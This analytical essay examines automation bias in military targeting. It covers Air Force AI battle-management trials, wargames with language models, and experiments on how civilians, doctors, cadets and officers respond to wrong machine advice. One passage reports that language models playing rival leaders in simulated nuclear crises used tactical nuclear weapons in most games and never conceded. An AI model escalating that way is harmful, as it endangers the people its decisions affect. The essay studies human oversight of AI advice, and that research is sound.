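The July figures are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. Major General Robert Claude gave times of eight seconds and 16 minutes in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. That is a ratio of 120, so the officers were presumably timing different things. Claude also said that not all the machine's plans would work. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which a battle manager who knows the weather should catch easily.

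Catching it among thousands of options is harder. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem. The software ranked its suggestions, so an officer would look at the top few and rely on the ranking to rule out the rest.

The September result is the most striking, but the experiment compared software with people and did not score the two together. It also compared the best tool with typical human performance. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund explained that the organisers had deliberately put the staff under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.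 Everyone received about 20 pages of documents, which people forgot or misremembered under pressure, while the company behind the best tool had reorganised all the data so that its software could read them.

Even with those caveats, a score of 97 per cent would be hard for a reviewer to improve on. A reviewer who rejected only 3 per cent of the good plans would have to catch 97 per cent of the bad ones to avoid making the result worse. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, so the 48 per cent score does not rule out reviewers doing that well. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Having people improve the software's drafts is closer to the creation tasks where teams did well.

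In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund says he sees crews moving to a role "on the loop", in which the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations and people make the final decisions. By the usual definition, these crews would still be in the loop, but as reviewers of the computer's recommendations. The trials' organisers have released no figures on how often participants overruled good and bad advice.

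In May 2026 the Air Force linked three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched weapons to them and wrote the plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reports that Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said a job that had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier was now so quick that they could do five or six. The Air Force was still analysing the data in July. Linking tools saves time but lets mistakes accumulate. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 73 per cent of the time.

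A Space Force member led the crew in another trial in July 2026. Software from the Air Force's research laboratory measured each run with and without the companies' tools, according to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Henley reports faster work but gives no figures for speed or quality.

### People and language models in simulated crises

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a wargame about a US-China crisis. The 214 experts, divided into 48 teams, advised the American president as Chinese militia boats gathered near a US carrier group close to Taiwan. Each team first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon, then had to respond after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of experts in the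 same game.

The models and the experts chose about half of the 21 actions at similar rates. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon do the targeting. When the models wrote a team's discussion, the simulated experts hardly disagreed, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths.

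The researchers told some teams that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and varied how well trained its crew was. Neither had a detectable effect on the experts' recommendations. With 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect, but people with calibrated trust would treat an inaccurate weapon differently from an accurate one.

Lamparth and colleagues designed the game to have no best choice, so it cannot show whether people or models decided better. It measured how well the models imitated people, and those models are now several generations old.

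Newer models have played similar games, mostly against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in nuclear crises. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare, and in two cases the game caused it by randomly escalating a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. The models never made even a symbolic concession when they were losing. No people played, so it is unclear whether officers under the same rules would have shown more restraint. League and Dawson (2026) ran a nuclear border crisis with AI players and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the cause of the escalation is also uncertain.

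In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries played against an AI opponent. They played five turns, covering about 24 hours of a crisis, with deliberately incomplete information. The attachés and outside specialists then judged whether the AI had behaved as Russia plausibly would. The game tested the AI as a stand-in for an enemy, which is useful for training but does not show whether attachés would decide better with an AI adviser than without one.

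### An adversary, fear and consequences

The DASH staff fought a simulated enemy, but the accounts of the trials mention no attempt to deceive the software. Deception could change whether a human reviewer improves accuracy. A reviewer who overrules 10 per cent of right labels and 50 per cent of wrong ones helps whenever the machine's accuracy is below about 83 per cent. If decoys cut the machine's accuracy from 90 to 60 per cent, this reviewer raises it to 74 per cent. In a trial without decoys, the same reviewer would have lowered accuracy from 90 to 86 per cent. But if the decoys also fool the reviewer, who then catches only 10 per cent of the wrong labels, the team's accuracy is 58 per cent, slightly below the machine's 60 per cent alone.

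Organisers can create time pressure, as Ohlund did, but they cannot make a battle manager in Las Vegas fear dying in the next minute. Such fear could lead a crew to accept whatever the machine recommends, or to fire when it advises waiting, and these trials cannot show which is more likely.

Nobody dies in a trial if a participant approves a bad plan, and nobody has to answer for it afterwards. Some people would check more carefully if lives depended on it, while others might be glad to have a machine's recommendation to justify their decision. The trials are also short, and in July 2025 the programmers often sat beside the battle managers, ready to fix problems. A crew in its fourth month of quiet watches no longer finds the system new and doesn't have programmers on hand. Researchers have to mix wrong advice with right advice to measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, and they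 have done this mostly with civilians.

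## Experiments on civilians who receive wrong machine advice

Wrong advice tests automation bias best when people can tell that it is wrong. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reported one of the first controlled tests in which they could. Later experiments on attack decisions gave participants less chance to check the advice, which makes the results harder to interpret.

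### The simulated flight

Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, a report for the American space agency NASA. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving circle, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had only the map and gauges. The other half also had a computer that was meant to announce each event and tell them which button to press. Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had warned the students that the computer could make mistakes but that the map and gauges were always right.

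Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, an omission rate of 41 per cent, compared with 0.18, or 3 per cent, for students without it. Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, a commission rate of 65 per cent, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Almost a quarter of them followed all six.

Even so, the computer helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer on the other 12. If their habits had stayed the same, a computer that failed on more than about 20 per cent of events would have left them worse off than having none. Skitka and colleagues wrote that unaided students outperformed the others, which was true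 of the events on which the computer failed but not of all 100.

The students underestimated the computer, guessing on average that it had announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. They still followed it when it was wrong, so underestimating a machine is evidently not enough to make people check it. Students who said the computer had let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though they answered that question only afterwards.

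Armed forces often rely on a second person to catch what the first one misses. Skitka tested whether this helps by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot shared the monitoring and also did multiplication problems. The crews followed an average of 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and pairs did no better than individuals. Two people who each miss 54 per cent of wrong instructions and check independently would both miss only 29 per cent, so the partners cannot have been checking independently. An analyst and a commander who look at the same ranked list may have the same problem.

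Professional pilots also made these errors, despite their experience, in scenarios that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues designed. When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An officer could likewise give an investigator a sincere but false answer about whether the screen supported the machine's advice.

### Why people stop checking

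A person who follows a wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. Skitka tested these explanations by asking 70 students to imagine flying an airliner. The computer reports a fire in one engine, but the gauges show that the other engine is failing, and the pilot must decide which to shut down. The researchers told the students how reliable each source was, using three levels for each and covering every combination. The students generally followed the more reliable source, and showed no significant preference for the computer when the two were equally reliable. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong instructions mainly because they do not look at the gauges. The students made their choices on paper and did not have to operate a joystick at the same time, but the result suggests that people can weigh a machine's advice sensibly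 when the contrary evidence is in front of them.

A similar scenario set in a nuclear power station revealed a different bias. When the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether a shutdown was needed, students leaned towards the shutdown, whichever source had indicated it. The preference was stronger when they believed that wrongly doing nothing could release radiation. An air-defence crew may therefore follow a "hostile" label partly because it calls for action, and might act just as quickly on a person's warning.

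The most obvious reason people don't check a machine's advice is to save effort. If a machine is wrong once in 100 cases and each check takes ten seconds, a person who checks everything will take nearly 17 minutes to find each mistake. Skipping checks is reasonable if the mistakes are trivial, but not if one of them could kill a busload of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts automation bias. But in the simulated flight, students with the computer reported working as hard as the others and finding the task as difficult.

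Divided attention may explain more. The students had to track a constantly moving circle themselves, so they had good reason to leave the gauges to the computer. If they did, they gained little, because they did not track the circle significantly better than students without a computer. A targeting officer who leaves the video to software to answer three radio calls makes a similar choice.

People also check a machine less when it has a good record, which would explain why recruiters with a better AI read applications less carefully. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

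Cummings applied these ideas to urgent military decisions in a 2004 conference paper. Cummings argued that people who accept a computer's solution as correct tend to disregard contrary information or stop looking for it, and that time pressure makes this worse. One example was the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. If an urgent target appears, the operator must work out which missile can reach it in time and which of the original targets can wait. Software can recommend a missile immediately, but in a simulation of this task, operators chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong.

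Checking a missile recommendation takes longer than reading a gauge, because the operator has to repeat the computer's comparison of distances, flight times and priorities. Doing this properly uses up the time that the computer was supposed to save. Cummings advised against high levels of automation for such decisions, and in other work also warned that the display may act as a moral buffer.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

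Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested a task closer to air defence on a much larger and more varied group. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Respondents had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's.

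Respondents began with five untimed practice rounds and learned after each whether they were right. They averaged 2.65 correct answers, when guessing would have given 2.5. In the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to answer and could not see all of the aircraft clearly. After most first answers, they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. Respondents could then change their answer. The advice was right only half the time, whatever the description.

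Respondents changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Because the advice was randomly right half the time, it would have contradicted the first answer in about half of those rounds. If respondents rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed their answer in nearly half of the disagreements.

Participants deferred more often to advisers that had been extensively tested. They preferred the human to the AI when both had been extensively tested, but preferred the AI when both were still in training. More skilled participants relied less on the AI. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed more than 25 per cent of their answers after its advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. People who distrusted AI in general took little account of how well the algorithm had been tested, so telling them about its test results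 would probably not have corrected their distrust.

The best-known finding is that people with moderate knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn scored respondents on a single index of what they knew about AI, how much they had heard about it and whether they had used it. With other characteristics held constant, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20 per cent for people at the bottom of the index, 25 per cent for those with a moderate score and 16 per cent for those at the top. The researchers compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. On this explanation, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot trust it less because they have seen it fail.

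The evidence for the upper end of this curve is thin, because only 25 of some 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. Based on the published coefficients, the curve peaks at about 0.42 on the index, while the average respondent scored 0.23. If knowledge causes the difference, an average person who learned somewhat more about AI would become more likely to give way to the machine's advice, and only much more learning would reverse this. That would be a reason to worry about very short courses for operators. But people chose how much to learn about AI, so those who know a lot may differ in other ways, such as being more stubborn about their answers.

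Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer could correct a mistake or introduce one. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is therefore a better measure of how well people judged when to follow the advice. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, this share rose from about 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

However, a newer study described in Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* found that people who knew more about AI overestimated their own performance with ChatGPT by more than novices did. The two studies measured different things, and a person could pick good advice and still overestimate how well they did. But together they make it hard to assume that general knowledge of AI protects an operator.

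### A robot that disagrees at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had to rely on memory, whereas those in Horowitz and Kahn's study could at least examine part of an aircraft. In each of 12 rounds, a participant playing a drone operator saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each. Every picture carried a symbol, either a tick for enemies or a wavy line for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

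A robot then gave its opinion, agreeing in half of the rounds and disagreeing in the other half, regardless of whether the participant was right. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths. The robot had said that it could be wrong. Nobody learned during the exercise which answers were correct.

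The first experiment had 135 students. When the robot disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time. Their final accuracy in those rounds was 53.8 per cent, compared with 72.1 per cent for first answers across all rounds. When the robot agreed, they almost never changed their answer. Across all rounds, final accuracy was about 63 per cent. UC Merced's *Study* (2024), the university's account of the research, reports a fall from roughly 70 to 50 per cent without explaining that this applies only to rounds in which the robot disagreed.

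The students did not give way blindly. If they had reversed right and wrong first answers equally often, their accuracy after a disagreement would have been

0.721 × (1 − 0.583) + 0.279 × 0.583 ≈ 0.46

Their actual score of 53.8 per cent means that they reversed about 53 per cent of their right answers and 72 per cent of their wrong ones, assuming first answers were as accurate in these rounds as in the others. They had some sense of when they were guessing. Students who kept their first answer had also been more confident in it than those who changed it. But because most first answers were right, the students still changed nearly twice as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

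In the second experiment, 423 adults did the task online and reversed their answers in 67.3 per cent of disagreements. Holbrook and colleagues report that accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. Accuracy would have fallen only to 45 per cent if people had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, yet in their statistical model, people again kept right answers more often than wrong ones. These results are inconsistent, so the first experiment is the safer guide to how well people could still tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

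The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants changed their answer in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and in 65 per cent with a box that displayed text. Targeting software without a face or voice could therefore have much the same influence. In both experiments, participants were less willing to reverse a first judgment that the people in the picture were civilians than one that they were enemies, so they were more easily persuaded to withhold a strike than to carry one out.

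Whether this counts as overtrust depends on what the participants had reason to believe. If two judges disagree on a yes-or-no question and err independently, the better judge is more likely to be right. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so by their own estimates they were often right to defer to it. Those estimates were mistaken, and participants had little evidence to base them on. In the first experiment, each student had seen the robot make only one judgment before the test, in a practice round where the researchers had programmed it to agree with the student.

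The students in the simulated flight made a different mistake. They knew which source was reliable and could see it, but often did not check it. A better display might have helped them, whereas Holbrook's participants needed to know how often the robot was right.

### Advice from language models

Language models can give reasons and sources with their answers, which should make their advice easier to check. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested such advice on 46 doctors, who answered medical questions with and without a model's help. The model raised their accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When doctors had been right on their own and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer 64.6 per cent of the time.

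Citations made the doctors more willing to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. When the model cited a source, they adopted 77 per cent of its correct answers in cases they had got wrong alone, up from 34 per cent without a citation. But the share of wrong answers they resisted fell from 92 to 35 per cent. The doctors seem to have treated a citation as a sign that the answer was right. Analysts who count sources without opening them could make the same mistake with a target nomination that lists three intercepted calls and a satellite picture.

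*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in five experiments that access to AI advice, most of it wrong, nearly eliminated participants' willingness to suspend judgment. When they had no reward for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. They must have given up some correct answers that they knew or could have worked out.

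This matters in air defence, where "unknown" is often the correct label for an aircraft and gives the crew a reason to keep looking. A study that makes people choose between friend and enemy, as Horowitz and Kahn's did, cannot show whether they stop answering "unknown".

### Applying the results to war

Holbrook and colleagues say that they did not intend their task to resemble real targeting. A targeting officer can usually replay the video, ask for another picture or telephone the analyst, while their participants could rely only on their memory of a symbol. The 58 per cent reversal rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often officers would accept a wrong target. It is more relevant when an officer has no practical way to check, for instance when software matches a voice on an intercepted call to a name and the strike must happen within a minute.

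Horowitz and Kahn's task has a similar limit. Kahn and colleagues point out that in the harder rounds, respondents could not have confirmed the answer by looking, because one identifying feature was completely hidden. The study also could not detect omission errors, because respondents could correct an answer only if they had received advice. The simulated flight is still better evidence on omission errors, even though its participants were students watching gauges.

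Horowitz and Kahn defend the use of ordinary adults by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and that there is no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. Their own results weaken this defence. Respondents scored little better than chance in practice, and the best of them relied less on the AI, so people who identify aircraft for a living might well rely on it even less. West Point cadets who later did the same task followed wrong AI advice less often than civilians of similar age and education. But the doctors, who were answering questions in their own field, still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

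The lack of feedback is more realistic, but an armed force can test its software before using it and tell officers how often and in what conditions it was wrong. Holbrook's participants did not have this information.

Real danger might make people more careful. In the experiments on "I don't know", small payments for accuracy led participants to consult the AI less and overrule it more, although they still suspended judgment far less than people without the AI. Such payments are a weak substitute for having lives at stake. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect, but that pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors. An officer who takes responsibility seriously may therefore do better than a volunteer in an experiment, but ordering officers to be accountable may change little.

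The frequency of wrong advice may matter as much as the stakes. The advisers in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment and the robots in Holbrook's were wrong half the time, and no armed force would knowingly field software that bad. Even the computer in the simulated flight was wrong or silent on 12% of events. The students used it for little more than an hour, too short to build the record of success that a missile crew may have with its system.

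## Experiments on soldiers and cadets who receive machine advice

In three recent experiments, American cadets, Israeli military personnel and Australian trainee officers all deferred to machines less than the civilian studies would suggest. Only the American study compared its participants directly with civilians. The Israeli study measured how often people approved strikes, not whether they were right to approve them. A survey of senior American officers covered only what would make them trust AI.

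### West Point cadets and young civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets volunteered from a compulsory course in international relations. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier nine-country survey who had attended university and were no older than 25.

The researchers counted errors in the five easier rounds because those were the only ones in which participants could check the advice by eye. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of 1,592, or 9 per cent.

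These percentages understate the effect of wrong advice because the totals appear to include every easier round in which an AI gave advice, and the AI was right in about half of them. Kahn and colleagues also modelled the wrong-advice rounds alone, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3), and the ranges do not overlap.

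These rates still include people whose first answer was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, wrong advice agreed with these people and gave them no reason to switch. In the practice rounds, cadets had averaged 77 per cent and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the test were no better, cadets abandoned about 11 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice (8.3 ÷ 0.77) and civilians about 35 per cent (18.2 ÷ 0.52). If all their first answers were right, the figures are 8 and 18 per cent. Civilians were therefore roughly two to three times as likely as cadets to abandon a right answer after wrong advice.

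Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that the two groups were equally prone to algorithm aversion. The counts are weak evidence for this. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, and the researchers coded 229 of those as rejections. If cadets had really rejected nine-tenths of the correct advice, they would have done badly, but they were good at the task. More likely, the coding counted anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, including the many cadets who had already given the same answer as the AI. The researchers concede that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer, so it is unknown how often cadets rejected correct advice that they needed.

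Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers said the machine adviser had been extensively tested as when they said it was still in training. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Calibrated trust requires attention to test results, but that attention did not help the cadets here because the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right.

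Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably explains the cadets' resistance, but they did not test this. West Point also selects its students, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. The cadets were also more often men (72 per cent, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians), and most of the civilians were not American.

The civilians had also answered three years earlier, in 2022. The researchers argue that this does not matter, because recognising a wing shape does not depend on technology and most people still know little about AI. The first argument is sound for people's initial answers but weaker for their response to advice, because three years of using chatbots that sometimes invent facts could have made anyone warier of it.

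General knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain the cadets' results. Cadets averaged 0.41 on the index of AI background, compared with 0.25 for the civilians. In the original survey, people who scored about 0.42 were the most likely to change their answers, so cadets should have been unusually easy to sway. The scores are only roughly comparable because the researchers had changed the index's weights, but AI background made no significant difference in the new analysis.

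### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, is by far the largest of these studies. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and tested its effect on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either the software or human intelligence officers.

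The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes two results that the researchers had thought possible. People might defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because it is unclear who is responsible for an AI's mistakes.

Shereshevsky (2026) found in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved more strikes when the information came from officers than when it came from a machine. The gap was widest when a strike would cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

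The extra detail was a form of "explainable AI", software that shows some of the basis for its output. It also led participants to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the study's abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026). A reader commenting on Schneier's post says that the explanation consisted of three items of source data for each strike, and that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

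Approval rates do not show whether people catch a machine's errors. Suppose that 80 of 100 proposed strikes are sound and 20 are mistaken, and that a staff approves 70 when analysts propose them but only 60 when software does. Distrust of the software could have stopped ten mistaken strikes or ten sound ones, and the approval rates would be the same.

A staff that prefers human analysts can still show automation bias. Suppose it approves 95 of those 100 strikes when they come from analysts and 90 when they come from software. It trusts the software less than the analysts, but it still approves at least ten of the software's 20 mistaken strikes, so it trusts the software too much. If the software really is worse than the analysts, extra caution towards it is good calibration, not algorithm aversion.

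It is equally hard to say whether the explanations helped. If they closed the gap by increasing approvals of the software's strikes, that was an improvement only if the additional strikes were sound. Doctors who saw a language model's citations accepted more of its answers, both right and wrong. An officer given three items of source data can check them but cannot tell what the software left out.

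### Australian trainees and labels on video

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in 2024. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote-controlled weapon to protect colleagues at a checkpoint 500 metres away. Their orders were to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

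Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each, a stranger appeared and took out a weapon, a camera or a phone. The trainee could click to shoot or let the clip play to the end. A third of the clips had correct labels on the people and objects, a third had wrong labels, and a third had none. The labels imitated those of Athena AI, a commercial product that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them.

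The labels had no detectable effect on the first 54 trainees, who saw clear video. The researchers suspected that the images were too easy to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees, but again found no significant effect. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the fuller account, gives the share of correct decisions for each kind of label.

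| Label | Clear video | Blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6 per cent | 69.4 per cent |
| None | 78.2 per cent | 66.7 per cent |
| Wrong | 75.9 per cent | 72.2 per cent |

(Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues attribute these figures to one of two series of clips, but they average out to the totals for both series, so they probably cover all the clips.)

The study was too small to rule out a sizeable effect. Each figure is based on about 216 decisions for clear video and about 108 for blurred video. If the decisions were independent, the margin of error for the difference between two labels is about 8 percentage points with clear video and 12 with blurred. In both rounds, the researchers could have missed a drop in accuracy of about ten points caused by wrong labels compared with correct ones, and they would probably have missed an effect as large as the one on West Point cadets.

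The trainees also had good reason to ignore the labels. Half of the labels were wrong, and when there are only two possibilities, a label that is right half the time is no more informative than a coin toss. The researchers had warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, and many trainees said they stopped trusting them after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest using labels that are right 80 per cent of the time in future experiments. Ignoring those labels would mean giving up useful help.

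Some trainees needed that help because they often misjudged what they saw. The researchers estimate from their model that, in clear video, trainees made the right decision about 94 per cent of the time when a man in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when he held a camera, which means they shot him about two times in three. The researchers chose a camera with an unusual shape because soldiers do come across unfamiliar objects.

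Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that with clear video, decisions were right 96.1 per cent of the time when the correct choice was to hold fire, and 68.9 per cent when it was to shoot. But those figures fit the other results only if they mean that 96.1 per cent of the trainees' decisions to hold fire were right, and 68.9 per cent of their decisions to shoot. On that reading, and assuming that half the strangers were armed, the trainees shot about 44 per cent of the people holding a camera or phone. They were therefore too quick to fire, and they were using their own judgment rather than a machine's.

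A correct label would have been most useful in the clips with the camera, because trainees recognised the rifle so reliably that labels could hardly improve those decisions. But the published model estimates only the average effect of labels across armed and unarmed strangers, so it could hide a benefit in the camera clips.

The experiment found that the labels had no effect, but trainees often reported one. With blurred video, 45 per cent of answers about wrong labels said the label had made the decision worse, and 38 per cent of answers about correct labels said it had helped. The trainees may have been mistaken, like the pilots who remembered seeing confirming signs that had never appeared. They also remained confident when they were wrong, and were more confident with blurred video than with clear video.

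### What senior American officers say they would trust

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The American armed forces draw their generals and admirals from such officers, most of whom were between 36 and 55. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify*, earlier surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers had mostly described attitudes without testing what caused them. Lushenko therefore randomly varied nine features of an imaginary technology, including its precision, its autonomy, who regulated it and how many civilians were harmed. Each officer rated how much they trusted nine versions, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

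Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology under shared control, so their trust did not simply rise with the degree of human control. They trusted AI more for gathering intelligence than for strikes, and more when American or international rules governed it. Whether China or Russia also used it made no clear difference.

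Harm to civilians had the greatest effect on trust. Trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian casualties, about 0.31 lower than when there were at most two casualties. One officer was willing to accept civilian casualties if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology because it seems likely to perform as expected. But the officers knew each technology's results when they rated it, so a low score could reflect disapproval of the deaths as easily as doubt about the machine. The study is also less relevant to advice for commanders than its title suggests, because the officers rated military technologies used in a large war and received no recommendations.

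Stated distrust does not reliably predict behaviour. The students in the simulated flight underestimated their computer's reliability but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Lushenko's results are therefore better evidence of what senior officers will demand before they adopt a system than of how their staffs will use it when tired.

### Why soldiers and civilians gave different results

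The studies are easier to compare by the share of correct answers that people abandoned after a machine gave a wrong one. Some of these shares are estimates based on the published totals.

| Participants | Task | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook's students | Remembering a symbol | About 53 per cent |
| Doctors advised by a language model | Answering medical questions | 35 per cent |
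| Young civilians | Identifying aircraft | 18 to 35 per cent |
| West Point cadets | Identifying aircraft | 8 to 11 per cent |

Much of the difference between the cadets and young civilians may come from skill. The civilians were barely better than chance in practice, and someone who is guessing has little reason to reject advice. Skilled civilians in the original survey also relied less on the AI. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and the gap remained, but five practice rounds measure skill only crudely. If skill is the main cause, an officer who resists bad advice about aircraft may still accept bad advice from software about whose voice is on an intercepted call. The doctors' figure shows that skilled people can also be swayed by bad advice.

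The amount of visible evidence probably helps explain why the Australian trainees ignored their labels while Holbrook's students deferred to a robot. The trainees could watch a stranger for 20 seconds, but the students had only their memory of a picture. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people favour what they see for themselves over second-hand information. The amount of visible evidence cannot explain the difference between cadets and civilians, because both groups saw the same aircraft.

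The stakes were imaginary in all of the studies, but participants seem to have taken them into account. Israeli personnel were warier of the software when more civilians were at risk. Holbrook's participants also resisted the robot more when it contradicted their view that someone was a civilian. People other than soldiers are therefore also reluctant to kill on a machine's advice, but this reluctance does not protect people whom a soldier has already mistaken for the enemy, as the case of the man with the camera shows.

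The studies also measured different things. The West Point study measured mistakes people made after wrong advice, the Israeli study willingness to approve strikes, and the Australian study accuracy with labels that were useless on average. Only the West Point study directly supports the claim that military participants resist wrong advice better than civilians, but it tested future officers, not the sergeants, analysts and experienced commanders who do much of the real targeting work.

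Resisting machine advice can also lead to mistakes, which these experiments were largely unable to show. In both the American and the Australian study, the machine was right only half the time, so participants lost nothing by ignoring it. But a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time and ignores software that is right 95 per cent of the time makes 23 mistakes in 100 cases, when following the software would mean five. To find out whether cadets adjust their trust to a machine's accuracy or just resist its advice, researchers would have to test them with an accurate machine as well as an inaccurate one.

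### Long shifts, many targets and superior officers

The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes including a questionnaire. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out that their trainees were never tired, whereas real operations can last for hours. Some trainees also complained that the clips were too slow to create urgency. Lushenko acknowledges that a survey cannot reproduce the anxiety and sleep loss of a crisis.

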